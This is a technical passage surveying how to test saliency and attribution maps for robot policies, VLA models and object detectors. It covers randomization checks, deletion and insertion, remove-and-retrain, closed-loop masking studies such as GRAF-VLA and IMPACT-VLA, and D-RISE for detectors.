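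The test result also depends on how the maps are preprocessed. Taking absolute values hides changes of sign. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passed the test when the comparison used signed scores. Rescaling each map by its minimum and maximum lets one extreme pixel set the scale for all the others, so Binder and colleagues suggest dividing by the square root of the average squared score instead.

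### The order of the layers

When the test randomizes layers from the output down, the early layers stay trained for most of it. If those layers do not respond to a bare wall, the output cannot depend on the wall, even with random layers above them. A faithful map should therefore leave the wall dark as long as the early layers stay trained, and so keep some resemblance to the original map.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomization. Binder and colleagues calculate the probability that a group of weak activations contributes more to a randomized neuron than a group of strong ones. The probability is about 3% for two groups of equal size whose activations differ by a factor of ten.

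Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The explanation also hardly changed, as it should have, because the network's behaviour had hardly changed.

Hedström and colleagues suggest randomizing from the input up, or comparing only the trained network with a fully random one. They also propose a test that needs no similarity measure. It computes the entropy ξ of a histogram of the map's scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values, and reports the relative increase after full randomization:

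(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

This test assumes that a random network should produce a less orderly map. It often changed the ranking of methods and put guided backpropagation ahead of plain gradients. Its rankings are not reliable either, because a control that assigned random scores did not always come last.

### What passing and failing establish

Sarpong and Commey call passing the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. A pass shows that the weights or labels affect the map in some way. Grad-CAM passed, but it also highlighted animals in a strip of the image that one specially built network could not use.

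An unchanged map counts against a method only if the randomized model behaves differently from the trained one and its correct map should look different. If both conditions hold, an engineer cannot use the map to find out what the model learned in training.

Binder and colleagues accept randomization as a yes-or-no test but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. In occlusion tests, which cover highly scored regions, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that ranked above it under randomization. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passed the yes-or-no test. The test is therefore a weak filter, useful mainly for catching broken software and maps that are close to an edge detector's output.

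### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They used guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to explain class scores and box coordinates. They did not test Grad-CAM or SHAP.

For the weight test, they explained 15 detections in everyday photographs and scored the maps produced with randomized weights on six visual criteria, such as whether the map looked like an edge detector's output. A higher score means the map is more sensitive to the weights.

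| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad did not change any of these scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the explanation method. One reason is that guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The two methods therefore behave alike on that detector, so the good score there is not evidence in favour of guided backpropagation itself. In Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high.

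The label test used an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. All four methods gave different maps for this detector than for the correctly trained one, although for some objects the maps differed only in strength and texture.

The paper reports in its discussion of results that every method passed the weight test, but in its conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passed. Because the study relied on 15 detections and a visual checklist, it is better evidence that each detector needs its own test than that any particular detector is explainable.

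### Transformers and robot policies

*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps from trained and randomized classifiers on 565 photographs. Each cell gives the rank correlation of the maps' absolute scores, then their HOG similarity. Values near zero mean the map changed.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
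| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

Gradient saliency therefore passes on a standard vision transformer as well. KernelSHAP maps look almost unchanged when compared using HOG, because their regions follow outlines in the photograph, which stay the same when the model's weights change. But the region scores before and after the change were nearly unrelated, so for SHAP it makes sense to compare those scores instead of the finished maps.

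The randomization left the normalization layers at their trained values, along with the transformer's class token, the vectors that encode each patch's position, and the weights that compute attention. Some of the remaining similarity may come from these parts.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a map built into a vision transformer, also shows that a single measure can mislead. After randomization, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap of the top tenth of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but opposite rankings.

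*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for its method SplitLRP on VGG16. After the last three layers were randomized, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity 0.99, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. Most of the network still had its trained weights, so some similarity would be expected under Binder and colleagues' argument.

Developers of new methods for explaining transformers often run the weight test on their own work, and published results tend to be favourable. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), randomizing only the vectors that represent each class reduced accuracy on bird photographs from 92.0% to 1.5% and the rank correlation of the explanations from 1 to 0. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) also report large changes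 in their maps.

A map can depend on the learned weights and still highlight the wrong region. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied 11 classifiers, including two vision transformers. Pretraining made the explanations depend more on learned weights but did not consistently improve their overlap with the regions experts had marked.

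All these transformers are classifiers. A VLA policy adds a language model and an action decoder, so a method that passes on the image encoder alone may behave differently on the whole policy. Zhao and colleagues use gradient saliency to argue that STAR, their method for adjusting a VLA's activations, makes the action depend more on the object named in the task. The object's pixels scored higher with STAR under changes to wording, object appearance, layout, task and visual context. Computing saliency on a randomized copy of the policy would give a useful comparison, because if the object scored high there too, its sharp edges might explain part of the result.

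### Small changes to the image

A map can depend on the learned weights and still differ greatly between two frames that look the same. For the two-pixel score s = u + 0.02 sin(100v), gradient saliency ranks v above u at v = 0, where their derivatives are 2 and 1. Brightening v by about 0.016, or four steps on the 0–255 scale, raises the score by only 0.02 but lowers the derivative for v to 0. The derivative for u stays at 1, so v now ranks below u.

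In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for and found barely visible changes to photographs that left the predicted class the same but made gradient saliency and integrated gradients produce very different maps.

Whether this is a fault of the map is debatable, because the instability in the two-pixel example comes from the function. Kokhlikyan and colleagues likewise link it to a lack of smoothness. They cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who manipulated maps through nearly invisible changes and suggested replacing ReLUs with the smoother Softplus to make maps more robust. SmoothGrad also helps in the example. At σ = 0.02, the averaged derivative for v is 0.27 before the change and 0 after it, so u ranks first both times.

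Stability alone is a poor sign of quality, since an edge detector is very stable but doesn't use the model at all. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much integrated gradients maps changed when the image changed slightly, and got 0.29 for a trained Inception network and 0.32 for a fully randomized one.

### Models built to mislead

Someone who controls the training can also manipulate the maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned classifiers with an extra penalty that depended on their attribution maps. The classifiers lost little accuracy, but their maps, including those from Grad-CAM, no longer showed the relevant regions. A randomization test would not expose the manipulation, because the misleading map depends on the learned weights and disappears when they are randomized.

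Anders and colleagues (2020) argued that such manipulation exploits directions in which real images do not vary. To counter it, they proposed removing the part of an explanation that lies in those directions, which requires estimating how real images vary.

Slack and colleagues hid a model's bias from SHAP by adding a detector that sent SHAP's artificial inputs to a harmless model. A robot policy could work the same way. Suppose its grasp score depends only on the shadow in ordinary frames, but only on the handle when part of the frame is grey. The score is 1 when both regions are visible or only the shadow is greyed out, and 0 when the handle is greyed out, with or without the shadow. The Shapley values are then 1 for the handle and 0 for the shadow, even though the policy uses only the shadow in ordinary frames.

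Filling the gaps with realistic content makes this deception harder, because the altered images are harder to tell from real ones. For a policy from an outside supplier, the safest check is to remove the real shadow by changing the lighting and see whether the grasp changes. For an in-house policy, an accidental reaction to grey patches is more likely than deception.

### Running the tests on a robot's model

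The published procedures are for classifiers and detectors, so some of these steps are adaptations.

1. Choose a few dozen frames with several objects in view. Fix the target score, layer, baseline, regions and any noise seed before looking at the maps.
2. Save the raw, signed scores at their original resolution. For Grad-CAM, that means one value per cell or patch, and for SHAP one value per region.
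3. Randomize every learned part between the image and the action, including normalization layers. Check that the actions really change and that the output is not constant. Repeat with several random seeds.
4. Compare the maps by signed rank correlation and by the overlap of the top tenth of scores, and look at SSIM as well. Include an edge detector and a map of pure noise as controls. The first should stay the same and the second should change completely.
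5. If the maps change, randomize the image encoder, language model and action decoder one at a time to see which of them the map depends on.
6. For a policy small enough to retrain, shuffle the demonstrated actions among the training frames, train until the policy fits them, and compare its maps with the originals. If the image encoder stays frozen, this tests only the parts that training updates.
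7. Add noise at the level of the robot's camera, keep the copies for which the action barely changes, and check whether the same regions still rank highest.
8. Drop any combination of method, layer and target whose map survives full randomization. If the ranking changes under camera noise, average the scores over larger regions or several noisy copies and repeat the tests.

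## Testing whether the highlighted regions drive the robot's actions

A map that passes a randomization test can still be wrong about a particular region. To find out whether the handle or the shadow drives the arm, an engineer has to change that region and record what the policy does. For some questions, there is a proof that even a method with strong mathematical guarantees cannot replace this experiment.

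### What attribution scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

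The theorem is about what happens when one input changes slightly, such as whether a slightly stronger shadow would raise the grasp score. Suppose a policy's only input is the strength of the shadow, which is now 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the shadow's attribution to equal the change in score from the baseline, f(0.5) − f(0), which we can take to be 0.3. The attribution is 0.3 whether the score rises steadily past a shadow strength of 0.5, levels off at a strength of 0.4, or peaks at 0.4 and is already falling at 0.5. But a stronger shadow would raise the score in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third.

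Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible. For any attribution score and any behaviour near the image, some model has both. The proof needs two conditions:

- The baseline includes content outside the small neighbourhood in question. A black image or a set of training images normally does.
- The class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in the given way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition.

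Any rule that answers the question from the attribution score alone then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. No rule can guarantee more than guessing does, and a coin flip achieves 0.5 on both measures.

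This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce such unfavourable models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three small image datasets and tested how well the methods could tell whether brightening or darkening a single pixel would raise the output, and whether the pixel mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, as did gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME. Single pixels seldom matter much in a photograph, so the experiment is weaker evidence about scores for whole regions. With a single baseline image, the theorem also stops applying once the change is large enough to reach the baseline.

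The paper has a positive half as well. For sufficiently small changes, a rule based on the gradient always gives the right answer, provided the gradient exists. For larger changes, repeated queries work. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the question is whether some change of up to δ moves the output by ε or more. Trying n random changes to one input never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

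1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary independently. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number needed for a sensitivity above 90% at roughly 20,000, which would take about 17 minutes at 50 milliseconds per query. Varying the strength of the whole shadow as a single input reduces this to a handful of queries.

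### Claims about game-playing agents

Researchers who publish saliency maps of trained agents have seldom tested whether the highlighted regions drive the agents' actions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

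Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the displayed score. They altered the game rather than the pixels so that the agent would still receive a picture the game could produce. They computed gradient saliency and two kinds of map made by covering or blurring parts of the screen.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map highlighted a "tunnel" through the bricks, which fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But the highlight evidently depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence. It faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

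In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright in the saliency map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the reward the agent earned, but the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern over time as before. Changes in saliency and changes in reward were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly showed that the score display mattered, but the display's brightness did not reliably predict how badly the agent would play when the score was altered.

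The results did not support the last explanation, that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's saliency had no consistent relation to its distance from the player, and moving an enemy closer or further away barely changed its saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools, and recommend stating each explanation as a falsifiable claim. The claim should name the highlighted object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. For the robot arm, the claim could be that the policy locates the mug by its shadow and will reach to one side of the mug if someone moves the lamp.

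Later work shows that such predictions can succeed. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* summed attribution scores over whole objects and 50 frames for Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. The bricks received about 60% of the attribution in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks sometimes made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely, but barely affected the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which had received little attribution, affected none of the agents. Summing the scores may have helped, and so may comparing agents instead of interpreting one agent's map in isolation.

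### Deletion and insertion

When researchers can't rearrange the scene, they usually edit the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two standard tests for classifiers.

The deletion test removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each removal. If the map highlights the pixels the model uses, the probability falls quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. A good map makes the probability rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

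An example calculation uses the grasp score min(1, a + b), where a = 1 for the handle and b = 0.5 for the shadow. Each region counts as half of the image, and straight lines join the points of the curve.

| | Handle ranked first | Shadow ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Score after removing 0, 1 and 2 regions | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Score after adding 0, 1 and 2 regions | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
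| Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The map that ranks the handle first does better on both tests. The tests use only the order of the regions, so integrated gradients (0.67 and 0.33) and Shapley values (0.75 and 0.25) get identical results here. Some papers plot the loss of performance instead of the remaining performance, so a higher deletion score is better in those papers.

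The result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because the first pixels added to a plain canvas may form a shape of their own. An oval patch, for example, could lead the classifier to predict a balloon.

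### Removing pixels and retraining

The output may change because the altered image is unfamiliar to the model, as in the balloon example, and Shapley values share this weakness. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network could not use it.

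Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each method and percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the more useful information the map had found.
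5. Compare the result with that of a random ranking and an edge detector.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining the model after removing features, using artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the useless features were removed first, so the worst possible ranking appeared to work. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

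On photographs, gradient saliency, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than the random ranking. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: one averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is a different model from the one being explained and may use whatever information remains. If the handle and the shadow both indicate the mug's position, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original model used only the handle.

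Blurring an attribution map can also improve its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed maps with a standard filter, which cannot add any information about the model. Scores still improved in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed regions. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the researchers removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, but only 28% when they removed half as one random rectangle. A map with compact highlights can therefore score well without being more faithful.

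For a VLA model, ROAR would require retraining billions of parameters for each method and removal percentage, and the retrained policies would differ from the one on the robot. A precaution that doesn't require retraining is to remove random regions too and compare the results, since both sets of images differ from those the policy was trained on. Song and colleagues' rectangles show that the random regions should match the highlighted ones in both shape and size.

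### When the next observation depends on the action

A classifier's test ends with its output. A robot acts on the output, and its next camera frame depends on that action.

A single-step test ignores this. The software records a frame, queries the policy once with the original image and once with the masked one, and compares the two outputs. For navigation models that choose among discrete actions, *Explaining Navigation Decisions* measures the fall in the log-probability of the chosen action a*:

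ΔNLL = log q_clean(a*) − log q_masked(a*).

If masking the highlighted regions lowers the probability of a left turn from 0.8 to 0.2, the log-probability falls by log 4, or about 1.39. For continuous actions, the effect of masking can be measured by the distance between the action chunks predicted with and without the mask.

In a closed-loop test, the software masks each camera frame and the robot carries out the action it computes from the masked image. The usual measure is whether the task succeeds. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses such a test to check whether the regions that attention maps highlight are necessary for the policies π0.5, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA. It masks the target objects, the gripper, the robot's body or the background throughout an episode. The study interprets each drop in success according to which region was masked and what replaced it, because hiding a gripper is a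 different disturbance from hiding a wall.

The two kinds of test can rank regions in opposite orders. Suppose a gripper descends towards a mug in 20 steps, and at each step the policy corrects half of the sideways error it sees. Masking region A pushes every movement 1 cm to the side but leaves the error visible. The error then follows

e ← 0.5e + 1

and settles at 2 cm. Masking region B pushes every movement only 0.5 cm to the side, but it also hides the error, so the policy stops correcting and ends up 10 cm away. A single-step test at the start gives 1 cm for A and 0.5 cm for B. If the gripper can tolerate an error of 3 cm, only the loss of B makes the grasp fail.

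Single-step tests are still useful because they take little compute, work on recorded frames, and show why the robot made a particular movement. However, they are a poor basis for claims about what the robot needs to complete a task.

### GRAF-VLA: masking patches on Evo-1

Agrawal and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same maps in November 2026. They explain Evo-1, a VLA model with a 14-layer language model and an eight-block action decoder that runs 32 times to produce each action chunk.

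GRAF-VLA computes a map as follows:

1. Backpropagate from the summed squared outputs and keep the positive products of attention weights and gradients, for the language model and for all 32 decoder runs.
2. Combine the heads of each layer, with more influence for heads in which attention coincides with positive gradients.
3. Combine the layers, with more influence for those with large gradients and for later ones. In the language model, relevance builds up from layer to layer, so the result accounts for earlier mixing of the tokens. In the decoder, the method averages over the 32 runs.
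4. Standardize the language model's result and the decoder's result and add them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

Agrawal and colleagues compared these maps with random patches and with plain attention. They adapted the attention method from one for discarding unimportant image tokens, and computed attention from either the shallow layers alone or all layers. They removed a patch's content inside the image encoder, just after the network had turned the patch into a vector.

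In the closed-loop test, the software chose new patches at each observation, and the robot executed the first 15 actions (14 on LIBERO) before the next one. The table gives the percentage of successful runs over 50 Meta-World tasks and 40 LIBERO tasks, with ten runs per task. Lower is better for masking, and higher is better when only the top patches remain.

| Test | Random | Attention, shallow layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
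|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, mask top 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, mask top 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, keep top 10% | 7.0 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 22.2 |
| Meta-World, keep top 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, mask top 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, mask top 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, keep top 30% | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
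| LIBERO, keep top 50% | 57.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 80.2 |
| LIBERO, keep top 70% | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

The random column shows roughly how much chance affects these figures. Masking a random half of the patches is the same condition as keeping a random half, yet success on Meta-World was 33.2% with masking and 29.6% with keeping, and on LIBERO it was 52.5% and 57.2%. Differences of less than about five points may therefore be due to chance.

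GRAF-VLA has a clear lead on Meta-World. Hiding about 26 of the 256 patches, chosen using its map, reduced success to 18.8%, so the map had found regions that the policy needs. But some of the gap to the random control may have other causes. Highlighted patches tend to cluster on objects, and hiding a compact area harms performance more than hiding scattered patches. Choosing new random patches at each observation may also reveal what the previous selection hid, while a map that follows the target keeps the target hidden.

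On LIBERO, shallow attention did better when few patches were masked or kept, the cases that mattered most. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the second camera lets the policy make up for patches missing from one view, which would make the exact ranking less important. That could explain why masking a few patches did less harm in general, but not why one ranking beat the other by 18 points.

The single-step test also slightly favoured attention. On Meta-World, masking the top 40% of patches changed the action chunk by an average distance of 19.0 with attention and 18.1 with GRAF-VLA, and attention produced the larger change at every level from 20% to 80%. On LIBERO, the area under the masking curve was 4.4% larger for attention. The closed-loop test on Meta-World, however, strongly favoured GRAF-VLA. One possible reason for the difference is that the distance includes actions the robot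 never executes, since it discards most of each chunk. Another is that a change in the action can be harmless in one direction, while a change of the same size in another direction makes the task fail.

Tuning may also account for part of GRAF-VLA's lead. Agrawal and colleagues chose its settings by closed-loop success under masking and insertion, the same measure as in the final comparison, though with different random seeds. They left the attention baseline at its published settings, but a fair comparison would tune both methods. The attention baseline's win on LIBERO at the smallest fraction is more striking because it was untuned.

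The masking tests leave some of the highlighted regions unexplained. At the start of one LIBERO run, the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate, but the brightest object in the map was a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the policy may treat the bottle as an obstacle. Removing it could test this. Several maps also highlighted an empty corner of the image. The researchers attribute this to patch tokens that store information about the whole image, and expect that masking the corner would hardly affect the robot, but they did not test this separately. Their masking method might not settle the question, because it empties the patch at the beginning but leaves the token in place for later layers to use.

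### IMPACT-VLA: which input matters when

*IMPACT-VLA*, from September 2026, computes the scores themselves from closed-loop runs. Its players are the inputs of OpenVLA-OFT (two cameras, the robot's state and the instruction) in each phase of a task, and a coalition's value is task success.

For each task, the method takes one successful run and divides it into phases at the points where the executed actions change abruptly, such as when the arm stops approaching and the gripper closes. Because the policy outputs eight actions per query and cannot react to a changed input between queries, the method moves each boundary to the nearest query. It replaces an absent camera's image with a mean image, an absent robot state with the mean state, and an absent instruction with empty text. Every run starts from the same initial scene, but later observations come from the altered run, not a recording.

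Replacing the top players in the Shapley ranking reduced success more than replacing those with the largest immediate effect on the action (0.810 against 0.670). The difference held in a task-by-task comparison, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Keeping only the top players restored little success with any ranking, presumably because the policy needs most of its inputs for most of the task.

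In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. On the tasks that test spatial relations, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the robot's own state mattered most later. On the tasks that test different goals, the instruction contributed strongly at the beginning. An attribution map that is accurate for a single frame can therefore be wrong for the rest of the task.

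The top three players stayed largely the same whether the replacement content was mean images, grey, blur or noise, with an overlap of 86% to 93%. The size of the scores changed more, so *IMPACT-VLA* recommends relying on the ranking. Its estimates from 128 sampled orders also seem accurate enough for ranking players, since their rank correlation with the true values was above 0.89 in small artificial games with known Shapley values.

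A policy can also compensate for missing information. When two inputs could partly replace each other, the average contribution of the later one rose from 0.025 to 0.082 if the earlier one was missing. In 62.5% of the redundant cases that qualified for this analysis, the later input helped the robot complete the task even though the arm did not return to its original path. Comparing the arm's path with the original one therefore cannot replace checking whether the task succeeds.

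The study covers one policy in simulation, and each analysis starts from a successful run, so it does not explain why a particular attempt failed. It also assigns Shapley values to whole cameras, so it cannot distinguish the influence of a handle from that of a shadow in the same image.

### Planning a region test

An engineer could combine the two approaches to investigate the wrong-cup failure. The players would be the handle, the shadow and the table, and a coalition's value would be how often the arm reaches for the grey cup. Three regions form eight coalitions, so testing each one 20 times takes 160 runs. That is practical in simulation and possible but tedious on a real arm.

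The number of runs limits what such a test can detect. If the true success rates in two conditions are 50% and 40%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 390 runs per condition, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a gap as large as the one between random patches and GRAF-VLA on Meta-World requires only about 17 runs per condition. Ten attempts per condition on a real robot can confirm that a region is essential but not that it is irrelevant.

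It makes sense to start with single-step tests on recorded frames, using random regions of the same size and shape as a control, and to keep closed-loop runs for the few regions the engineer plans to make claims about. Where possible, the last check should change the scene itself, for example by removing the lamp that casts the shadow.

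## Explaining object detection, navigation and grasping

Many robots run several smaller networks instead of one large policy. For example, a detector finds a mug, a navigation policy drives the robot to the table, and a grasp network chooses where the gripper closes. An engineer can explain and test each network separately. In published work, "SHAP" may refer to scores for image regions or for sensor readings such as joint torques.

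### One map for one box

A detector that finds six batteries in a frame needs six maps, because the evidence for each battery lies in a different place. Ordinary Grad-CAM merges them, as Zhao and Chan found with a group of people. D-RISE, which needs only the detector's outputs, keeps them apart by comparing positions:

1. Choose the detection to explain, with its box Lₜ and class probabilities Pₜ.
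2. Cover random parts of the image and run the detector again.
3. Compare each new detection j with the chosen one: S = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) · cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) · Oⱼ.
4. Keep the highest S for this mask.
5. Repeat with N masks and score each pixel by M(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ mᵢ(x, y), where mᵢ is 1 if mask i leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it covers it.

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine measures how similar the class probabilities are, and Oⱼ is the objectness. If a mask hides the chosen battery but not its neighbour, the neighbour still has the right class and a high objectness, but S is 0 because the two batteries' boxes don't overlap.

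In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to two robot workplaces. They used YOLOv8, whose standard software returns only the most likely class and a single confidence value for each box, so they dropped the class term and used S = IoU · O.

If the score S leaves out the class label, the maps explain where the detector found an object and how confident it was, but not why it chose the label. Suppose covering a handle changes the label from "mug" to "cup" without moving the box or lowering the confidence. S stays the same, so the map doesn't show that the handle affected the label. To investigate why a grey cup was labelled "mug", an engineer needs to include the label in S, for example by setting S to 0 whenever the label changes.

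### A shared workspace and a battery kit

The first set of images shows a person and a robot arm working side by side. It has 96 images from three cameras, and each image contains at most one person and one gripper. Andres and colleagues explained detections in the 18 test images. The second set has seven images, taken from above a table where a robot assembles a battery kit. The researchers explained detections in all seven, including those used for training.

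The paper that introduced D-MFPP also compared D-RISE with LIME and with RISE, the version of D-RISE for classifiers. D-MFPP keeps D-RISE's similarity score but masks superpixels of several sizes instead of random patches.

The ordinary deletion test is misleading when an image has several objects of one class. If two people stand in the workspace and the test erases one, the detector still finds the other, so the confidence for "human" stays high and a good map scores badly. Andres and colleagues therefore define D-Deletion, which records at each step the highest confidence among detections that have the right class and overlap the original box by more than a set IoU threshold. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better.

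The individual batteries show how much this matters. The last column gives the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the right box.

| Method | Deletion | D-Deletion | Brightest pixel in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.75 | 0.28 | 32% |
| RISE | 0.77 | 0.44 | 1% |
| D-RISE | 0.62 | 0.03 | 100% |

LIME and RISE produce one map for all the batteries in an image, so they can't explain the detection of a particular battery. This limitation is obvious in D-Deletion scores but barely visible in ordinary deletion scores.

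The two measures also differ for the gripper, although no image contains more than one. With D-RISE's maps, the deletion score is 0.28 and the D-Deletion score is 0.006. The detector must have kept detecting grippers in the altered images, but in the wrong place or with boxes that overlapped the original one too little. For a safety system, those false detections may deserve as much attention as the map.

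In the workspace images, RISE and D-RISE both highlighted the person's head. On average, erasing the top-ranked 5.7% of the pixels was enough to lose or change the detection of a person. This result supports the suspicion that the detector misses people whose heads are behind a shelf, but Andres and colleagues did not test such a scene, and a shelf may affect the detector differently from erased pixels.

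### Superpixels, random masks and running time

The choice between D-RISE and D-MFPP depends partly on how many masks an engineer can afford. These are the D-Deletion scores, averaged over classes or detections (lower is better):

| Masks | Workspace, D-RISE | Workspace, D-MFPP | Batteries, D-RISE | Batteries, D-MFPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
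| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.041 |

D-MFPP does better with 500 masks, and D-RISE does better with 10,000. But D-MFPP's workspace score gets worse between 500 and 1,000 masks, which suggests that chance strongly affects the scores with so few images.

A larger comparison favours superpixels more clearly. *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) tested the methods on 5,000 everyday photographs, again with YOLOv8. With 5,000 masks, D-Deletion, where lower is better, was 0.228 for D-RISE and 0.118 for D-MFPP. Even with 500 masks, D-MFPP scored 0.137. The paper's own method, also called D-CRISP, mixes random and superpixel masks and scored 0.119 when a quarter of the masks were random.

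One weakness of superpixels is that a single segment can contain both relevant and irrelevant pixels. In one photograph, the detector found a person reflected in a mirror. The superpixel methods highlighted the whole mirror, although the person filled less than about 30% of it. D-RISE focused more on the person's head.

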